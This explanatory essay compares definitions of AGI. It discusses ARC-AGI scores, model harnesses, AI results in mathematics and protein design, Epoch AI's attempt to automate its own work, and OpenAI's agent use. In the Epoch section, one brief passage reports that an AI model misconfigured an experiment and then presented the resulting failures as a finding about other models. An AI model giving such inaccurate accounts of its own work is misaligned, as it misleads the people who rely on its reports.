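François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, rather than by its performance, as Aguilera Briones (2026) explains in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a comparison of rival definitions. The measure has to account for what the system already knew and how much experience it needed. If two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first learned more efficiently. The comparison would be unfair if someone had taught the first player the standard openings beforehand.

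The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests based on this idea. The tests are meant to require only knowledge that everyone has, such as that objects persist and can be counted, so that education gives neither people nor AI much advantage. The scores below are for different systems and conditions.

| Test | What the solver does | High score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another, and applies it to a new grid | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
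| ARC-AGI-2 | Solves harder puzzles of the same kind | 91.25% (winning competition entry, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Plays simple games without being told the rules or the goal | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's set-up | Plays the same games | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

A reasoning model beat the first test, so ARC Prize (2025) credits the test with pinpointing when AI reasoning systems arrived. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent on the second test. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the source of the December 2026 scores, reports that four teams passed 85 per cent a year later.

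*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry in which several agents separately write and test small programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. It scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices and not to any one component. This is some evidence that the puzzles did not require a single missing mechanism, because if they had, one invention might have accounted for most of the rise in scores. But many of the choices were ways of fitting a large model onto limited hardware, so we can learn little from them about how the model itself reasons.

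Another result suggests that skill at ARC-AGI-2 can be narrow. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. That is higher than the best competition score of 2025, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. The leading language models are thousands of times larger, and a model this small is unlikely to be able to plan a rail journey or diagnose a faulty dishwasher. Aguilera Briones makes the broader criticism that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them still reveals a real gap in ability.

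### What changed on ARC-AGI-3

The third test is harder to prepare for because each game has its own rules. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score by a leading model was 0.51 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026 and 7.78 per cent in July.

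OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, achieved the July score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to memory. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only what it writes in its notes. When OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, its scores tripled. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up.

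Zeng and colleagues built their own harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its notes and tools. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 per cent with no change to the model, though they reran the games it had done badly on and kept the better score.

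GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a few weeks later, did far better in both set-ups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives its scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, and from 96.7 per cent with no reasoning effort to 99.9 per cent in OpenAI's own. Once the model could keep its earlier work, extra reasoning made hardly any difference. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have reflected poor note-keeping more than poor reasoning. But the choice of set-up does not fully explain the scores, since the best score in the standard set-up also rose from under 8 to over 81 per cent between July and December.

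Whether evaluators should credit a result to the model or to its harness, the software around it, depends on what they want to know. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. ARC Prize now reports scores for both the model alone and the whole system.

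ARC Prize also compared GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. In OpenAI's set-up, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

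This is good evidence that an AI can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience of that game. It is weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because the count of actions leaves out everything the model learned in training. People also bring years of experience, but Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read, and probably on many kinds of practice problem. The count also leaves out computation. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

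ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not think Astra has shown this. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### The definitions compared

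The table applies the four tests of a coherent target to the three approaches.

| Definition | Boundary | Agreement | Transfer | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Detailed, but general reasoning is spread over three faculties | Unknown, since the paper profiles only hypothetical systems | Partly required: the test items are new, but their kinds are listed in advance | No pass mark |
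| CHC-based score | A detailed list of tasks | Little evidence, since the paper scores only two models | Mostly not required: developers could train for each ability | A score of 100 |
| Skill acquisition (ARC Prize) | Any skill a human can acquire, of which the tests sample a small part | Scores depend heavily on the set-up | Required, because the tasks are new | Clear in principle, hard to confirm |

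The end point of the third definition is hard to confirm because nobody can test every skill. The definition of AGI has stayed the same, although ARC Prize replaces each test once AI has beaten it. Each new test is designed to find skills that people still acquire more efficiently than AI, so replacing the tests does not raise the standard, even if it appears to. If nobody could find such a skill for years, it would be reasonable to conclude that the gap had closed, although it would not have closed on any particular day.

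Aguilera Briones asks the narrower question of whether a definition could settle a public dispute about whether AGI has arrived. The paper uses five criteria: whether evaluators could turn the definition into a test, and whether it requires breadth, specifies how autonomous the system must be, names a clear standard of comparison, and gives results that stay comparable over time. The CHC-based score and Chollet's definition both get high marks for testability, breadth and standard of comparison, and partial marks for the other two. OpenAI's Charter, which leaves "most economically valuable work" undefined, gets partial marks on all five. Claims that AI outperforms people at various tasks do worst, mainly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks.

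One person assigned these marks using criteria suited to a particular purpose, so the exact grades matter less than how the definitions apply to the same systems. Aguilera Briones considers the claim that AI had already reached AGI by 2025 because it outperformed well-educated adults on many tasks. The claim holds if outperforming people on a chosen set of tasks is enough. It fails on the CHC-based score, because GPT-5 could not store long-term memories, and it failed on Chollet's definition, because the best competition entry solved only 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Scores on that benchmark have since risen to 91 per cent, which removes that reason for rejecting the claim, though ARC Prize still does not accept that AGI has arrived.

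"AGI" therefore fails the agreement test as the name of a single target, because the same system can pass under one definition and fail under another. A laboratory that kept to one definition might still have a coherent target, but it would then matter who chose the definition and who judged the result. Aguilera Briones recommends recording who wrote each definition, who profits from a positive verdict and who can change the rules. OpenAI itself defined what would count as building a research intern, ran the tests and declared success. Burnell and colleagues work for a company whose models their framework would measure, but they ask for independent parties to check both the tests and the results.

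### Whether a measure has to settle what intelligence is

Burnell and colleagues can reply to many of these objections that they did not set out to give a definitive account of cognition. They offer the framework as a practical starting point and expect to revise it, since AI systems may develop abilities that people lack. On this view, a measure can be useful even while its subject is in dispute. Driving examiners, for example, can test people without a theory of driving skill. A developer who learns that a model beats 90 per cent of people at deduction but only 20 per cent at planning knows to work on planning, whether or not either ability is a separate faculty.

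The reply is partly persuasive, but a driving test is useful only if people who pass it drive more safely than people who fail. Similarly, a test of the ten faculties would need evidence that AI systems that score higher also perform better at real work. Burnell and colleagues say this evidence is still missing.

How precise a measure has to be also depends on its use. Aguilera Briones points out that a loose definition may be enough to give researchers a shared vocabulary, and that false alarms are acceptable in a definition meant to trigger safety precautions. A contract or law that takes effect when a company builds AGI needs a much more precise definition, because independent judges would have to reach the same verdict on the same system.

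## How general AI systems prove to be in use

Burnell and colleagues advise testing an AI system on the work it will do before relying on it, because researchers have yet to show that scores on separate abilities predict success at a job. By late 2026, records of AI systems doing mathematics, biology and office work could fill part of that gap, as could OpenAI's published figures on how its own researchers used such systems. This evidence supports the breadth reading of "general reasoning" better than any benchmark does, but it also includes failures that the benchmarks gave little reason to expect.

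### What real work adds to tests

Benchmark designers choose tasks that they can describe fully and score easily. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* points out that even benchmarks based on professional work consist of well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks. High scores would suggest that people can delegate more of their work to AI, but not that AI can do a whole job. Real jobs also include work that is less clearly defined. For example, someone who has to find out why a website is slow may need to ask which pages matter, discover that a colleague changed a setting last week, and decide when to stop looking. Users also make requests that no test designer thought of, so a system that succeeds in use is less likely to have done so only because its developer prepared it for a test.

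Nobody controls the conditions when these systems are in use, so it is hard to tell how much of a success is due to the model. The software around a model can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, and so can the prompt. When OpenAI released the prompt behind one successful proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was there to make the model put in enough effort.

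People may also do part of the work. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments, but people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving. Ten solutions from twelve attempts would suggest a much more reliable system than ten from a thousand.

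### Hundreds of open mathematics problems

OpenAI's next large release did include the number of attempts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted new results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, along with computer-checkable versions of some proofs. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress worth posting on about one problem in eleven.

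People gave limited help while OpenAI's unreleased model worked on the math problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Most took, on average, as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. People still supplied the problems, wrote the prompt and decided what to post.

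Mathematicians had left these problems open, so solving one in eleven would be a remarkable success rate for a person, particularly across so many subjects. Few mathematicians do research in more than a handful of areas. In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had described a new internal model that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems "across most areas of mathematics".

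The results don't seem to require a model built only for mathematics. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, a general-purpose reasoning model produced an earlier 2026 proof about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at that problem.

At least two explanations for this breadth don't involve a better general reasoner. One is that some of the problems were easier than they looked. Sutherland suggests that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and he expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. The other is that a model trained on papers from every area of mathematics can try methods that a specialist in one area has never learned. In this respect it is more like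 the whole community of mathematicians than like one of them, and Carruthers warned against treating a scientific community's achievements as evidence about an individual mind.

All 4,000 problems were also ones that someone had already stated. Hassabis would want an AI system to think of important conjectures as well as prove them, and a list of solved problems provides no evidence of whether it can think of them.

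### Designing proteins with some help from specialists

Protein design is a better test of breadth, because specialized AI systems had previously done most of it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can attach to. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design both shapes and amino-acid sequences by reasoning and writing code.

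In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to attach to five target proteins. It still depended on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). In a second experiment, the task was to write new sequences for parts of existing antibodies. The table shows some of the results, including some from computer tests in which nobody made the proteins.

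| Task | Where tested | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that attach to a target | Laboratory | 35 of 322 (10.9%) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | Laboratory | 128 of 182 (70%) | No comparison |
| A protein built around a given structural feature | Computer | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
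| A protein with a given overall shape | Computer | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | Computer | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The comparison in the first row is rough because success depends heavily on the target. Of the 35 proteins that attached, 18 were for one target and only one was for another, according to the Japanese site oaoage (*OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*, 2026). In the third row, only the unreleased model beat RFdiffusion, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below it.

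oaoage also lists the limits that OpenAI acknowledged. Attaching to a target is an early step towards a useful drug, and tests of stability, biological activity and safety come later. The models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks. They were also weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. Goldfeder and colleagues had used much the same task as an example of work better left to a specialist. They seem to have been right about it, but they would have had more trouble explaining why a general-purpose model did better than a specialist at fitting molecules to proteins.

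The results are strong evidence of broad ability, because the same family of models also writes software and plays unfamiliar games. They don't establish that one mechanism produces all these abilities, since the models that Han and colleagues studied used largely different neurons for different domains. It is also unclear how much of the skill with proteins transferred from other subjects, because a model trained on a great deal of biology has already learned about proteins.

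A model may also be general by writing specialised programs as it needs them, as OpenAI's account of one protein design suggests. The model was asked for a protein that would attach to IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells. It first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit. Feigenbaum and colleagues had suggested that people's generality might lie in learning new specialities as they need them, and a model that can program may be able to do something similar within a single task. It would still need a general ability to understand the problem well enough to choose which program to write, and this is the ability Fodor found most mysterious.

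### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

The same generation of models still has trouble with ordinary office work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others, the inconsistency Hassabis complained of.

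Epoch AI has tried to measure how general AI systems are in use by testing them on its own staff's work. In February 2026, researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents several of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. In October, the organisation ran a larger trial with six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would.

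In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models' output on each task against a rubric listing the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Epoch AI would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

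The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Hong and colleagues describe three kinds of failure:

- Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a cluttered chart with too much information in it. A human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.
- The models could suggest promising directions for research but had difficulty turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.
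- GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

The last mistake is the most relevant to general reasoning. Astra had set the token limit itself and presumably had the information that a model needs enough tokens to finish an answer, but it did not connect this with the surprising result. This is Fodor's problem of relevance on a small scale, since the fact Astra overlooked was part of its own experiment. Astra had usually needed fewer actions than people to master ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, so the ability to learn from a game's responses does not guarantee the ability to notice a flaw in one's own method.

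Low scores could result from poor reasoning, but also from the many standards that organisations never write down. A capable new employee might also produce a chart in the wrong style in the first week, but would then learn from the criticism. A model without continual learning may make the same mistake again unless someone puts the correction in its instructions.

Averages on a rubric are also a poor guide to how soon AI will be able to do a task alone. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. The chance that it meets all ten is that probability multiplied by itself ten times:

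| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model could therefore improve a great deal without completing many more tasks, then start completing most of them after gaining a few more points. Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 had already reached the standard on a basic chart-making task. They dropped it from the trial because the model usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. But real requirements differ in difficulty, and those still unmet may be the hardest.

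In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's employee standard, although those two were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The results are compatible because the index ranks models against one another and doesn't measure what any of them can do unaided. But together they count against treating "general capability" as a measure of readiness for work. The tasks are a small sample from one research organisation, and they lean towards writing, analysis and design.

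The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and audio. It consists of real freelance projects, and human judges compare each result with what a paid professional produced. Epoch AI's article on economic benchmarks put the top scores below 5 per cent. That figure may be out of date, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more projects than earlier ones.

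### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's September 2026 figures describe a less formal trial, in which researchers gave agents whatever work they thought worth handing over. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

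The figure of 3.1 measures running time, not output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that it equals 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human day, spread over several agents that may run at once. Three agents that spend all day on failed approaches count as much as three that solve the problem. An agent may also do a person's day of work in ten minutes, and the figure would then understate its contribution.

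Success rates, which are more informative, generally rose between January and July for both easier and harder tasks. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a correction that saved the project or a small clarification that any colleague might have needed, so the figure sets only a rough limit on how independent the agents were.

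OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and included only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome. This probably left out much of the most open-ended work, such as choosing a research plan, where nobody may ever know whether a different choice would have been better. The rising success rates are therefore evidence about tasks with checkable results, such as whether a program runs, and there is no comparable figure for the rest.

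Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning, partly because plans are shorter than code. Another reason may be that researchers, who still set the priorities, seldom asked for plans. The small share therefore does not show whether the agents could plan well.

People also delegate different kinds of work as they gain experience with agents. In January, OpenAI's agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, researchers were also using them much more for technical help and for monitoring experiments, and one team had stopped holding its sessions to help colleagues with technical problems. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that, outside the company's research teams, the share of its coding agent's users who had requested work that would take a person more than an hour rose to 70.2 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026. Requests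 for more than eight hours of work grew fastest, though from a low base. Researchers might also delegate more planning once they trust agents with it.

Testing whether agents can plan requires asking them to plan and judging the results. Epoch AI did this in a small trial, and the models had difficulty designing workable experiments. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers had good reason to keep doing some of the planning themselves.

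Uneven ability matters even if agents do most of the work. Suppose agents do 80 per cent of a research project ten times as fast as people and cannot help with the other 20 per cent. The project then takes

(0.8 / 10) + 0.2 = 0.28

of the original time, which is about 3.6 times as fast. The part that people still do has grown from 20 to 71 per cent of the total, and even infinitely fast agents could not make the project more than five times as fast. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

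### Checkable and open-ended work

The successes in mathematics and the failures at Epoch AI fit a pattern in which AI does best where someone can check the answer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Training is a plausible explanation, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. If the rewards come mainly from checkable work, and skill transfers only partly to other work, the gap should widen with each round of training.

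The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), by contrast, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he says he had previously thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and that he changed his mind largely because AI advanced so fast in mathematics. For his forecast to come true, the gap would have to close quickly. Larger models and more varied training might close it, if van der Weij and colleagues are right that variety favours strategies that work in many environments.

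The two views lead to different expectations about the same observations:

| Observation | If the gap keeps growing | If the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's tasks | Coding and analysis reach the employee standard years before design and research planning | All reach it within a short period |
| Human help in long projects | Remains frequent when the goal is vague | Becomes rare even when the goal is vague |
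| New training on checkable tasks | Adds little to open-ended work | Improves open-ended work as well |
| AI research in about 2028 | People still choose the questions | AI chooses them as well as the best researchers do |

A slow effect on the economy would be consistent with both. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A company might take years to reorganise around an AI system that was already as good as its staff at everything. Job statistics could therefore look much the same whether or not the gap had closed.

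The evidence that a gap exists is fairly good, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker. In 2026, AI advanced in mathematics from contest problems to open ones, while on Epoch AI's work the best agents went from failing every task in February to meeting 65 per cent of the requirements in October. The February and October tasks were different, and a solved conjecture and a better chart have no common unit of measurement, so whether the gap grew or shrank over those months depends on the choice of scale. It would be more useful to record when AI reached the standard of a competent professional in each kind of work, because dates can be compared across tasks as different as a proof and a research plan.

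Whether a task can be checked may also be only part of the explanation. Epoch AI's tasks differ from mathematics problems in other ways, such as relying on unwritten standards and knowledge of the organisation. Open-ended work is also harder to grade. If two experts agree about a chart's clarity only four times in five, even an excellent designer will not satisfy both every time. Protein design is an intermediate case, since a laboratory can test whether a protein attaches to its target, but only after someone has made it. Researchers could separate these factors by giving models an experienced employee's background knowledge and assigning open-ended work in a subject where the results eventually become clear. Choosing which of twenty experiments to run would be a suitable task, provided someone then ran all twenty.
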